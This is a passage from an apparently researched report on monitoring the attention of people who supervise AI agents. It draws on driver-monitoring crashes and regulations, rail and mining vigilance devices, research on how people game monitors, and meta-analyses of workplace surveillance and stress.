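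These figures are invented, because the studies of glasses and eye shape report poorer data but don't report false alarm rates. Dissanayake and colleagues' results can't provide those rates, since they recruited only people who could work comfortably without prescription glasses. An employer should therefore measure specificity separately for reviewers with and without glasses before relying on any alarm.

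Age may also matter. In one experiment that Abe describes, people drove around a closed track for two hours, once after 29 hours awake and once after a normal night's sleep. A driver-monitoring camera measured more eye closure after the sleepless night in 16 people aged 21 to 33, but not in 17 people aged 50 to 65. The camera may be less sensitive for older people, or the older drivers may have coped better with the lack of sleep.

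Abe reports that a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, increased eye closure in 15 healthy adults compared with a placebo. An alarm in such a case could correctly detect drowsiness, but it might also reveal to an employer that someone is taking medicine. Stimulants prescribed for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) can raise the heart rate, which might distort a score based on arousal. People with ADHD may also look away or fidget while still following the task. These effects could plausibly cause more false alarms, but that is an inference rather than a measured error rate.

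The evidence on EEG and hair is more direct. Electrodes need contact with the scalp, usually through gel or salt water. *Hair me out* explains that thick, curly hair can block the gel and weaken the signal. *Systemic Racism in EEG Research* adds that African hair absorbs less liquid, which may interfere with caps that use salt water. Braids close to the scalp can also make software more likely to reject parts of a recording, according to *Fostering inclusion in EEG measures of pediatric brain activity*. A male technician also could not fit the cap on a Muslim woman who wears a hijab, because these women don't remove it in front of men, according to *Inclusive electroencephalography practices for Black and Muslim participation*.

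Better equipment can largely solve the problem with hair. In *Inclusive mobile brain-body imaging achieves equivalent EEG data quality across racial groups*, Fakorede, Liao and colleagues (2026) compared 17 White participants with 17 from underrepresented racial and ethnic groups, nine of whom had textured hair. They used dry electrodes with flexible prongs that part the hair, and placed most of the electrodes along the middle of the head. They lost 8.3% of the data from White participants and 9.9% from the others, a difference well within what chance could produce.

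To get that result, staff discussed hairstyles with participants beforehand, scheduled sessions around hair appointments and advised against oils and gels. The task lasted only two minutes each time. An employer who wanted the same quality throughout a working day would have to ask some reviewers to change how they wear their hair.

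## Evidence from driving, rail, aviation and mining

Car makers and railways have monitored drivers' attention for years. Some of these drivers do much the same job as an AI overseer, watching a machine that usually works and taking over when it doesn't. This experience shows how attention monitors perform outside the laboratory and what employers do with the readings.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the software failed. The conditions were ideal for automation complacency. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000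 times, and the operator had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode.

A camera inside the car was filming her. During the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. Her longest downward glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the crash happened about 23 minutes later. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The final glance began about six seconds before the impact and lasted about five. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

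The software had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded the record of her movement each time. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then withheld emergency braking for one second, because Uber was worried about false alarms, and gave the operator no alert during that second. The design relied on the operator to be watching. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and brake in time to prevent the crash.

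The NTSB ruled out fatigue, so a drowsiness monitor would probably not have helped. A gaze monitor would have had plenty to detect. Uber already had the necessary footage, but supervisors rarely checked it, and usually did so after a report that someone had broken a rule. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators using phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at footage of this operator before the crash. She had a clean disciplinary record and had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

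The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's "ineffective oversight of vehicle operators" as a contributing factor. About five months before the crash, Uber had removed the second person from each car, which let it run more cars with the same staff. A second person would probably have objected to the operator watching a television show.

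After the crash, Uber brought back the second person and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a required break after two hours. It also installed a camera system that chimes when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor, who watches the video. The NTSB wrote that these changes begin to address the problem, but it did not measure whether operators became more attentive.

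Uber also changed the car. In its simulation of the crash with newer software, the car identified the pedestrian and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, early enough to avoid her without the operator's help. Uber was testing the fix on the case it was meant to fix, so the result probably makes the software look better than it is. Still, AI companies can also choose between making overseers more attentive and making the system less dependent on them.

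### What new European cars must do

New cars in the European Union must have separate warning systems for drowsiness and distraction. The European Commission's drowsiness rules, which have applied since July 2022, require a warning when the driver reaches level 8 ("sleepy, some effort to keep awake") on a nine-point sleepiness scale.

The system infers drowsiness mainly from how the person drives. Drowsy drivers make fewer small steering corrections and more large, sudden ones, and their cars wander more within the lane. Manufacturers may add physiological measurements only as a supplement. An employer of people who oversee AI can't easily copy this method. Software can continuously compare a car's position with the lane markings, but nobody can check most approvals of an agent's actions until something goes wrong.

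The distraction warning uses the driver's gaze. It became compulsory for new models in July 2024 under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 13.7.2023* (2023), and for all new cars and vans in July 2026, according to the Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). The regulation's technical *Annexes* (2023) define the distraction zone as roughly everything more than 30° below the driver's eye level, such as her lap and the centre console, but not the windscreen or the area just around it. At 50 km/h or more, the system must warn her after she has looked there for 3.5 seconds. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is six seconds. She can switch the warning off, but it comes back on the next time she starts the car.

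We can estimate what this warning would have achieved in Tempe. The operator's last glance began about six seconds before the impact, so a warning after 3.5 seconds would have come 2.5 seconds before it. The car was then about 46 metres from the pedestrian and needed about 22 metres to stop with full braking. At 20 metres a second, the operator would have had

(46 − 22) / 20 = 1.2 seconds

to look up, see the pedestrian and brake hard. Many drivers would need longer, although late braking would still have made the impact less severe. The rules also allow an extra 1.5 seconds in difficult conditions. A warning that late would have come just as she looked up by herself.

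The earlier warnings would have been more useful. Her 26.5-second glance would have set off an alarm more than 20 minutes before the crash, and others would probably have followed. A supervisor who received these alarms could have called her and ended the drive. The European rules don't require the system to alert anyone but the driver, which makes sense for a private car, but an employer can arrange for a supervisor to be alerted too.

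The official test of these systems requires only one driver, who by default wears no glasses or hat and has no facial hair except eyebrows. Manufacturers may include other drivers, and they should supply evidence that the system works for the range of people it is meant to cover. Still, passing the test is weak evidence that a system works for drivers who wear glasses.

### Two crashes with a working gaze monitor

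In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es crashed into stationary vehicles at over 70 mph and killed three people. Both were using BlueCruise, a system that steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road with her hands off the wheel. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head. If she looks away from the road for five seconds, the car warns her, first with a message or chime and then more insistently. If she still doesn't look back, the car slows down. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) includes the monitor's readings of each driver just before the crash.

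In San Antonio, the driver was following navigation directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds, he looked at the central screen for four seconds in total and at the road for one, in three glances of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each glance at the road was too short for him to recognise that the car ahead was not moving, and neither he nor his car braked.

The monitor classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. Its five-second timer reset whenever he looked at the road for at least 0.2 seconds, so alternating between the screen and the road never triggered a warning.

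The monitor had warned the driver twice, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. Both alarms were correct, and after each he looked back at the road briefly. The NTSB estimates that he was looking elsewhere for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. In a study of alarm accuracy, both alarms would count as successes, although neither kept his attention on the road.

In Philadelphia, the monitor recorded the driver as looking towards the windscreen throughout the last five seconds. But a picture it took two seconds before the crash shows her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another driver in the same position and asked him to look at a phone there. The monitor consistently recorded him as looking through the windscreen, because the camera sits below the phone and the phone is out of its view. The driver in the crash was also impaired by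 alcohol, which the system was not designed to detect.

Ford responded that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to a CNN report carried by the television station KTVZ. This makes the crashes more instructive, because the monitors worked as Ford had designed them to but used the wrong definition of attention.

Stricter definitions exist. Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars, also counts short glances that add up.

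| Standard | Longest permitted glance away | Limit on repeated short glances | What resets the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford's 2022 system | 5 seconds | None | 0.2 seconds looking at the road |
| EU rules, at 50 km/h or more | 3.5 seconds looking down | None | Left largely to the manufacturer |
| Euro NCAP, for top ratings | 3 seconds | 10 seconds in any 30 | 2 seconds looking at the road |

The San Antonio driver exceeded Euro NCAP's limit by looking away for at least 14 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. The EU rules would not have required a warning in the last five seconds, because none of his glances at the screen lasted 3.5 seconds. They also exclude the windscreen area from the forbidden zone, so a system need not notice a phone held in front of the windscreen. The European Commission acknowledges that its rules cover only long visual distraction. By July 2027, it plans to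 adopt requirements that reflect progress on intermittent distraction and on drivers who look at the road while thinking about something else.

An AI company that monitored gaze would likewise have to decide how long a supervisor must look at a command, whether looking away to read the documentation counts as distraction, and how much looking back is enough. If it chose wrongly, the system could record a distracted supervisor as perfectly attentive.

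### Whether crashes fell

We can't judge from crash investigations how well monitors work overall, because investigators see the cases where a monitor failed to prevent a crash but not those where a chime made the driver look up in time. A fair test would compare crashes per mile in similar cars with and without a monitor.

American crash data are too patchy for this. Manufacturers must report serious crashes involving partial automation, but many don't find out about them. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, while nine other manufacturers reported fewer than ten each. The NTSB attributes much of this difference to how the companies collect data, since Tesla's cars usually notify the company of a crash and Ford's were not designed to. No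 federal rule requires cars to record what the monitor was doing.

In Europe, the distraction warning has been compulsory in all new cars for only a few months. The Commission's announcement calls it one of several "life-saving systems" but gives no estimate of the lives saved. The Commission estimates that distraction causes 10 to 30% of crashes in Europe and that fatigue is a factor in 10 to 25%, but these figures don't show how much a warning helps.

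For drowsiness warnings, we can roughly estimate the largest possible benefit. If a system only just meets the required sensitivity of 40%, and every driver it warns avoids the crash, it would prevent 40% of fatigue-related crashes, or 4 to 10% of all crashes. The real figure would be lower, because some drivers ignore warnings or switch them off, and the system is required to work only at higher speeds. Even so, a 4% reduction across a continent would be well worth a slightly annoying chime. An employer with 50 reviewers would gain much less, and would have to weigh that gain against the burden on the people being filmed.

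### Watching for failures in a simulator

Gaze alone misclassified the Philadelphia driver, but other sensors might detect inattention in someone who is looking ahead. *Comparing the Relative Strengths of EEG and Low-Cost Physiological Devices* (Cisler, Greenwood and colleagues, 2019) tested this on 25 people, mostly students, who supervised a simulated self-driving car. An arrow flashed in the corner of the screen for 150 milliseconds about every 13 seconds. It showed that the automation was working 80% of the time and signalled a failure the other 20%, when the person had to press a button as fast as possible.

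The participants wore an inexpensive eye tracker, a heart monitor and an EEG cap, and the researchers tested whether these signals could explain how quickly people responded to a failure. The eye tracker and heart monitor, the two cheaper devices, could not do so reliably on their own. Alpha activity at the back of the head, measured by the EEG, helped when combined with heart-rate variability. So the devices easiest for an employer to introduce were the least informative, and the heart data was useful only with the EEG.

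This experiment is one of the closer laboratory parallels to agent supervision, since people watched a mostly reliable system for failures. But failures came about once a minute, far more often than a supervisor sees a dangerous command, and a red arrow tip made them easy to recognise. The researchers also modelled how quickly people responded, while a supervisor more often fails to respond at all.

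### Pedals, buttons and sensors on trains

Trains had simple attention monitors long before cars did. A driver must keep a pedal or handle pressed, or press a button at intervals to confirm that he is awake. If he doesn't respond, the device typically sounds a warning and then applies the brakes. This is a good way to stop a train whose driver has collapsed, because an unconscious person can't keep pressing a button at the right times.

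The device is much less suited to detecting inattention. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (Bosch, Kruschka et al., 2026) cites early experiments and studies of working railways in which drivers came to respond automatically and could operate the device correctly even when they were no longer following what was happening on the track. This can happen to drivers who aren't trying to cheat, because anyone who makes the same movement hundreds of times a shift will eventually make it without thinking.

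A pop-up that required a reviewer to confirm every few minutes that she was paying attention would have the same weakness, because she might click it as automatically as she clicks "approve".

Bosch and colleagues tested whether body sensors could do better. They recorded 14 professional drivers in a realistic simulator and another six on a railway line in Saxony that was closed to other trains. Each person drove for 15 minutes, spent about an hour on a tiring memory task, and drove for another 15 minutes. The drivers wore sensors for brain activity, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and skin conductance, and had to sound the horn when they saw an orange target beside the track.

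The drivers reported feeling sleepier after the memory task. On a nine-point scale, their average rating rose from 3.2 to 5.5 in the simulator and from 2.2 to 3.3 on the real train. But none of the sensors showed a statistically significant change.

| Measure | Expected with fatigue | Simulator | Real train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theta power (front of the head) | Up | Almost unchanged | Down |
| Alpha power (towards the back) | Up | Almost unchanged | Slightly down |
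| Blink duration | Up | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Skin conductance responses | Down | Almost unchanged | Up |
| Heart-rate variability | Up | Up | Up |
| Breathing rate | Down | Down | Down |
| Time to sound the horn | Up | Down | Down |

The lack of significance on the real train means very little. Only five drivers there had usable heart data. With five people, the test that the researchers used can't give a p-value below 0.06, even if all five change in the same direction. (The probability that five coin tosses all come up the same is 2/2⁵, or 0.0625.)

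Bosch and colleagues recommend heart-rate variability and breathing rate as the most promising measures, because both changed in the expected direction in both settings. I would be more cautious, because we would also expect both changes if the drivers had simply settled down after two hours with the researchers. In the coding-agent experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, arousal fell in much the same way while people became better at resolving defects.

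The train drivers didn't get worse at their task either. They sounded the horn sooner on the second drive (in the simulator, after an average of 3.7 seconds instead of 4.5), perhaps because they had learned what to look for. In the simulator, they also missed about as many prompts from the vigilance device on the second drive as on the first. Because performance didn't decline, the study can't show whether the sensors would detect a decline. It shows only that most of the sensors didn't register a moderate increase in reported sleepiness.

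Vibration interrupted the equipment's USB connections on the real train, and running several sensors at once overloaded the Bluetooth link. Blink data remained for nine of the 14 people in the simulator and three of the six on the train. These failures are the least relevant to AI overseers, because recording in an office is much easier. The drivers found the sensors fairly comfortable for a session of about two hours, though they liked the eye-tracking glasses least. Comfort in a single session is weak evidence of comfort in daily use.

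### Pilots and mine drivers

Aviation has produced much of the research on monitoring attention but has little practical experience with it. The cockpit review discussed earlier found no physiological monitoring system of this kind in operational use, so airlines cannot compare accidents before and after introducing one.

A monitor would have an obvious use in an aircraft if one pilot flew the cruise alone while the other slept, because it could wake the second pilot if the first fell asleep or became ill. It would only need to detect whether the pilot at the controls could still respond, not whether he was thinking about the instruments. Even so, it would have to be extremely reliable, because a missed alarm could leave nobody in control and frequent false alarms would ruin the other pilot's rest. The nearest equivalent for an AI company would be a night shift with one person on duty and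 another on call.

Some mines use EEG headwear, according to the same review, which shows that workers can wear such equipment on the job, but not that it prevents accidents. A fall in the number of fatigue alarms wouldn't prove that either, because the number could also fall if the mine raised the alarm threshold, changed its shifts or hired different drivers, or if drivers learned what sets off the alarm. A better test would be to give the equipment to some crews and not others over the same months, then compare their collisions and near misses.

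Mine driving is also an imperfect comparison for AI oversight. A driver who nods off is in immediate danger, so a device that wakes him is useful even if it can't measure anything else. An employer doesn't need a headset to notice when a labeler nods off, because she stops producing labels.

### Lapses that a camera can't see

Monitors in these industries mostly detect sleep, incapacity or eyes off the road, all of which are visible from the outside. These lapses matter because a car at 70 mph travels more than 30 metres every second. A crude measurement can be valuable if it arrives in time. In Tempe, anyone watching the live video would have seen that the operator was not doing her job.

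A supervisor who approves a dangerous command is usually awake and may be looking at it. She may even have checked it, but in the wrong way, as many people did in the coding-agent experiment. No driver monitor is designed to detect that kind of mistake. The closest case is the Philadelphia driver, whose monitor failed when her eyes were pointed in the right direction but her attention was probably on something else.

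A reviewer can also take more time than a driver, because an agent waiting for permission can wait a little longer, whereas a car can't stop in the middle of a motorway for the driver to take a second look. The employer can use that time to run an automatic check, show a clearer description of the command or ask a second person, without measuring the first reviewer's eyes or heartbeat.

The comparison with driving is much closer for overseers who let an agent run with automatic approval and interrupt it when something looks wrong, as many experienced users of Claude Code do. The agent may delete files within seconds, and a supervisor looking at her phone can't intervene. If a company relies on her to stop it, a camera that detects an empty chair or a lowered head could be as useful as it is in a car. But a supervisor who answers one prompt after another is more like the train driver who presses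 the button on time without paying attention to the track.

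## How people learn to satisfy the monitor

Most accuracy figures for attention sensors come from experiments in which participants had no reason to care about their blink rate or alpha power, because nothing depended on the readings. When an employer judges reviewers by these readings, they may no longer indicate attention as reliably as they did in the laboratory.

### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, a longtime economic adviser at the Bank of England, proposed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone tries to use it for control. People now usually quote a shorter version, which appears in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the rewording and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

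Goodhart's law concerns real regularities, not coincidences. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives the example of wedding rings. Ring sales in April predict weddings in June, but if a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry without them. Likewise, looking at a command may be good evidence of reading it, as long as nobody gains by looking without reading.

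*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as what happens when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. Here the goal is effective oversight and the proxy is the monitor's score. A reviewer can cause the collapse deliberately, by faking the reading, or unintentionally, as train drivers do when pressing the vigilance button becomes a reflex. Her employer can also cause it by raising the score without improving the review.

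An employer can do this without anybody cheating. A manager might raise the alarm threshold, or train reviewers to sit upright and face the camera. He might also keep the reviewers with the best scores and let the others go, which seems sensible but partly selects for measurement error:

score = attention + error

Suppose a reviewer's score is their attention plus some measurement error, and that the two are independent, vary equally among reviewers and follow a bell curve. Reviewers who score ten points above average are then, on average, only five points above average in attention. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that every inexact measure has this problem.

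With errors of this kind, a higher score still indicates more attention. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* shows that if very large errors are common enough, the relationship can reverse among the top scores. Faking could produce such errors. If an employer ranked labelers by mouse activity, the top of the list might be people who used a machine to move the mouse all day.

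### Learning the timing of a reminder

The best evidence of adaptation comes from drivers. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) lent a Tesla Model 3 for a month to each of 14 people who had never used partial automation. Its Autopilot system steers and controls the speed while the driver supervises. At the time, Autopilot monitored the driver's attention mainly by detecting slight turns of the steering wheel.

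If the car sensed no such movement, it gave a silent reminder, with an icon and a flashing blue light, for up to about 15 seconds. It then added a tone and, within a few more seconds, a continuous alarm. Finally it slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. A driver could stop the sequence at any point by turning a dial on the wheel or by nudging the wheel, which some did with a knee.

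Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26% and the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. Drivers had learned how long they could wait before responding. In the seconds around the initial reminders, they spent more of their time doing things unrelated to driving (up nine percentage points), looking away from the road (up nine) and keeping both hands off the wheel (up 33). After a reminder ended, they took their hands off again about a second sooner than in the first week.

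A much larger change underlies the 26% increase. In the first week, drivers already had a hand on the wheel when 80% of the reminders appeared, but weren't moving it enough for the sensor to detect. By the fourth week, this share had fallen to 43%. Multiplying these shares by the reminder rates gives a rough breakdown of reminders with and without a hand on the wheel.

| Initial reminders per 1,000 miles | Week 1 | Week 4 |
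|---|---|---|
| All | 262 | 331 |
| With a hand already on the wheel | 210 | 142 |
| With both hands off the wheel | 52 | 189 |

Drivers who were holding the wheel apparently learned to move it enough to avoid a reminder, but reminders to drivers with both hands off the wheel more than tripled. A fleet manager who tracked only escalated warnings would have reported a great improvement, because those fell from 4.2 to 1.5 per 1,000 miles.

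Part of the improvement was real, because long lapses, which are more dangerous, became rarer. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety ran the study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its summary, *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), warns that short lapses can become so frequent that the attention between them is of little use. The study can't show whether that happened, because the researchers analysed only the reminders and the ten seconds before and after them. It also had no comparison group without reminders and recorded only 72 escalated warnings. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

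The videos don't show how much of this was deliberate. A driver may have counted the seconds or just got used to the rhythm. The institute's president, David Harkey, blamed the design for training people to believe that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds". Similarly, if a tool warned someone supervising AI agents after three very quick approvals in a row, she could soon learn to pause before the third, perhaps without noticing.

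### Eating with a hand on the wheel

In a companion study, *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) gave 29 people a Volvo S90 for four weeks. Its Pilot Assist system also steers and controls the speed, and it warns drivers who take their hands off the wheel for too long. Volvo updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. They measured the share of motorway time that drivers spent on distractions such as eating, grooming or using a phone.

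| Group | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Driving manually, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, before the updates | 5.7% | 18.8% | 16.8% |
| B, after the first update | 7.4% | 24.7% | 9.6% |
| C, after both updates | 31.8% | 33.7% | 18.7% |

The large increases in groups A and B are based on very little driving. Group B used Pilot Assist for only 0.6 hours in the second half of the study, so its 24.7% represents about nine minutes of distraction across ten people. The increase in group A was not statistically significant. Group C provides firmer evidence because its drivers used Pilot Assist for almost 26 hours, and they were distracted for about a third of that time from the start.

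Group C also had the most insistent warnings, because the second update added a change of colour and increasingly urgent tones. But the researchers had recruited these drivers under different rules and told them more about the system's benefits, so their high level of distraction doesn't show that the warnings failed. The drivers might have been even more distracted without them.

Group B is the most useful example for an employer. In the second half of the study, the researchers never saw these drivers with both hands off the wheel while using Pilot Assist, but the drivers spent nearly a quarter of the time on other things, almost all of it on activities such as eating and grooming. A monitor that checked only for a hand on the wheel would have given them a perfect score without their having to learn any trick, because people can eat with one hand.

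### Weights, plastic heads and mouse movers

Some people cheat deliberately, and a small industry sells them devices for it. One product, the Autopilot Buddy, stopped Teslas from warning drivers who took their hands off the wheel, and its makers advertised it as a "nag reduction device". The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sent the makers a cease and desist letter, according to its *CONSUMER ADVISORY* (2018). Copies stayed on the market, according to Electrek's *Tesla’s self-driving safeguards fooled by $30 doll heads* (2026).

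Tesla later added the cabin camera to its monitoring, and sellers in China responded with miniature plastic heads, priced at $20 to $50, that drivers mount near the rear-view mirror. One owner reportedly drove for 30 minutes without an alert while eating sunflower seeds with one hand and filming with the other. Other sellers offer screens that show blinking eyes. Covering the camera would be cheaper, but software can easily detect that a face is missing, so the plastic head provides one for it to detect.

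China has punished at least one driver for this kind of cheating. eNCA's *China top court says drivers responsible despite autonomous technology* describes a driver named Wang who fitted a device that imitated a hand gripping the wheel, set the car to drive while he was drunk, and fell asleep in the passenger seat. A court jailed and fined him. In February 2026, the Supreme People's Court made his case a reference for lower courts, to establish that drivers remain responsible when assisted driving is on. The court warned that other drivers had also tampered with safety mechanisms (China Daily, 2026).

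Office workers do the same with mouse and keyboard monitoring. The American bank Wells Fargo fired more than a dozen employees in May 2024 after reviewing allegations that they had simulated keyboard activity, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wells Fires Over a Dozen for ‘Simulation of Keyboard Activity’* (2024). Banking Dive reports that devices and programs that keep a computer active cost between $4 and $40.

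Greater Manchester Police announced in *Misconduct investigation into 26 staff and officers following anti-corruption investigation* (2025) that it was investigating 26 people for "key jamming", or holding down keys to appear busy. The law firm didlaw's *Police sacks 50 keyboard jammers who faked working from home* mentions staplers and cans of fizzy drink as objects used to hold down keys. An officer in another force lost her job for using a picture frame. Greater Manchester Police also suspended home working, according to the BBC's *Greater Manchester Police home working ban amid 'key jamming' probe*, so the investigation presumably affected honest colleagues too.

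These cases show that people will cheat a monitor, but not how many do. The police force found its key jammers by looking for abnormal keystrokes. That catches obvious methods, such as leaving a stapler on a key, but the count would miss anyone who used a more convincing one.

### What each signal costs to satisfy

Once people learn how to satisfy a monitor, it is most useful if an honest reviewer can pass with almost no extra effort while someone who isn't reviewing has to work hard to pass.

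| Signal | Cost to someone who isn't reviewing | Cost to an honest reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze | Keeping her eyes on the screen, or fooling a weak camera system | Staying in view, recalibrating, and not looking away to think |
| EEG | Concentrating on anything at all | Wearing electrodes and repeating the calibration |
| Response time | Waiting | Slowing down if she reads fast |
| Planted errors | Finding the errors, unless she can recognise them as planted | A little time spent on artificial items |

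A minimum response time can reduce an honest reviewer's output more than an idle one's. The careful fast reader in the earlier labeling example needed 71 seconds for a task with a 90-second minimum. In eight hours she could judge about 405 pairs, but the rule limits her to 320, or 21% fewer. A labeler who spends the whole day on her phone and clicks every 90 seconds also completes 320. The rule deters people who are paid per task and click every few seconds to earn more, but not people who want a rest.

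Gaze monitoring is harder on reviewers who skip reading to do something else, such as use their phones, because they have to stop. Reviewers who only want to let their minds wander can still do so while facing the screen. Honest reviewers also have to put up with false alarms, which may be more frequent for those who wear glasses.

With planted errors, the easiest way to pass is usually to do the job. That stops being true if reviewers learn to recognise them.

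### Are brain signals harder to fake?

Supporters of EEG can reply that nobody sells a $30 device that produces convincing brain activity, and that few people can change their alpha power at will. Both points seem reasonable. An EEG headset would be much harder to fool with a plastic head than a camera is, and it could help show that its wearer was awake.

But a reviewer can satisfy the monitor without reviewing anything or faking a signal. If she concentrates on a crossword, her brain activity may look much the same as if she were concentrating on the agent's command. The people in the NASA cockpit experiment who reacted slowly despite a high engagement index weren't faking their signals, so better fraud detection would not have helped.

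Rewarding reviewers for high EEG vigilance scores could make their reviewing worse. These scores tend to fall during monotonous work, such as approving one harmless request after another. A reviewer who wants to keep her score up therefore has a reason to think about something more interesting. If a crossword keeps her engaged, a bonus for high scores may reward her for doing it.

The flickering prompt described earlier would make this harder, because the reviewer would have to put the crossword away and watch the prompt. But she could still do that without working out what the command does.

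### Defences and their limits

The Tesla drivers could learn the timing of the reminders because it was fairly regular. An employer can prevent this by checking reviewers at random times and telling them only that checks take place, but each check still has the monitor's usual error rate. With the earlier hypothetical monitor (80% sensitivity, 90% specificity), ten random checks flag a fully attentive reviewer once on average and a reviewer whose attention lapses 20% of the time 2.4 times. The chance of at least one flag is 65% for the first reviewer and 94% for the second. The employer therefore has to compare rates over many checks and ignore single failures. Random timing also doesn't help against a plastic head that stays in place all the time.

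Warnings make any monitor easier to learn, because a driver who gets an alert finds out what triggers it and what makes it stop. An employer could hide the readings from reviewers, but then the sensor couldn't bring their attention back in time, which is the main benefit of measuring it live. Mueller and colleagues suggest investigating warnings that adapt to the driver's record, so that someone who keeps triggering the first reminder gets stronger warnings sooner. This would target the pattern they found, in which initial reminders increased while escalations fell.

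Combining several signals makes faking harder. A driver who wants to fool both a wheel sensor and a camera needs two devices, and the software can check whether the head moves when the steering wheel does. But if either signal alone can raise an alarm and their errors are independent, two monitors with 90% specificity each have a combined specificity of 81%. False alarms in the hypothetical shift would nearly double, from 46 to about 87. The signals may also fail together, since a supervisor who looks at a command for ten seconds while planning her holiday could pass the camera, EEG and response-time checks.

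Employers can weaken the motive for deliberate faking by not tying pay or discipline to the score. Manheim and Garrabrant quote Campbell's law, which says that the more an indicator influences decisions, the more people are tempted to corrupt it. Without rewards or penalties, a reviewer has little reason to buy a mouse mover, and the employer can still use the score to suggest breaks. But people can still learn to satisfy the monitor without these incentives. The Tesla volunteers received $80 for completing an interview, not for staying attentive, and most never experienced a lockout, yet stopping an annoying reminder was enough of a reward for them to adapt. Reviewers may also suspect that their employer might look at the records when deciding whom to dismiss.

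The employer cannot tell from any of these measures whether the score is still informative, so it should regularly compare the score with how many errors reviewers catch. It can plant errors in the work and record a reviewer's score when they encounter one, starting before it acts on any readings. If reviewers at first catch 80% of planted errors when their score is high and 50% when it is low, the score is informative. If the two rates later converge, reviewers or managers have probably learned to raise the score without improving the review, and the employer should stop using the score.

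This takes a fair number of planted errors. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, distinguishing an 80% catch rate from a 50% one requires about 40 planted errors at high scores and 40 at low scores, while distinguishing 70% from 60% requires about 350 of each. A company with 50 reviewers who each get two planted errors a month could make the first comparison within a month, but the second would take about seven months. By then it would have 700 direct measurements of whether its reviewers catch errors, so the sensor might add little.

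## What monitoring does to the people monitored

Even a sensor that adds little information burdens the person it monitors. Psychologists have studied electronic monitoring at work since the 1980s, mostly in call centres and laboratories. Their results apply only by analogy to people who review AI, but they cover the outcomes an employer would care about.

### More stress, no clear gain in performance

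Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction*, combined 70 samples of people. Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, an early version of their analysis, combined 73. Both teams report correlations between monitoring and its outcomes. Because correlations are hard to picture, the table also gives the chance that a randomly chosen monitored worker scores higher than a randomly chosen unmonitored one, which would be 50% if monitoring made no difference. I calculated these chances by assuming two equally large groups whose scores follow bell curves.

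| Outcome | Siegel and colleagues | Ravid and colleagues (2020 version) |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.11 (56%) | 0.19 (61%) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 (44%) | −0.02 (49%) |
| Performance | −0.01 (49%) | 0.05 (53%) |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 0.09 (55%) | – |

These effects are small. On the lower estimate for stress, if 25 of 50 unmonitored reviewers exceeded a given level, about 29 of 50 monitored reviewers would. The difference may matter a good deal to those four additional people, since they could be monitored for hours a day over several years.

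Siegel and colleagues' stress figure combines laboratory studies, which found no correlation between monitoring and stress (0.00), with studies of real workplaces, which found a correlation of 0.16. Laboratory volunteers have no job to lose, so the workplace figure is probably more relevant. But it is also harder to interpret, because simple, repetitive work is the easiest for employers to monitor and may be stressful even without monitoring.

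The two analyses differ slightly on performance. Ravid and colleagues found a small positive correlation (0.11) between monitoring and how well people did their main tasks, but their broader measure of performance could be unrelated to monitoring. Siegel and colleagues had data on more people and found no correlation, with a 95% interval of −0.06 to 0.03. They also found none when they looked at the quality and quantity of work separately. The result for quality matters more for overseers, who are supposed to catch errors and not just get through more requests. One explanation they offer is that people concentrate on whatever the employer measures and neglect the rest.

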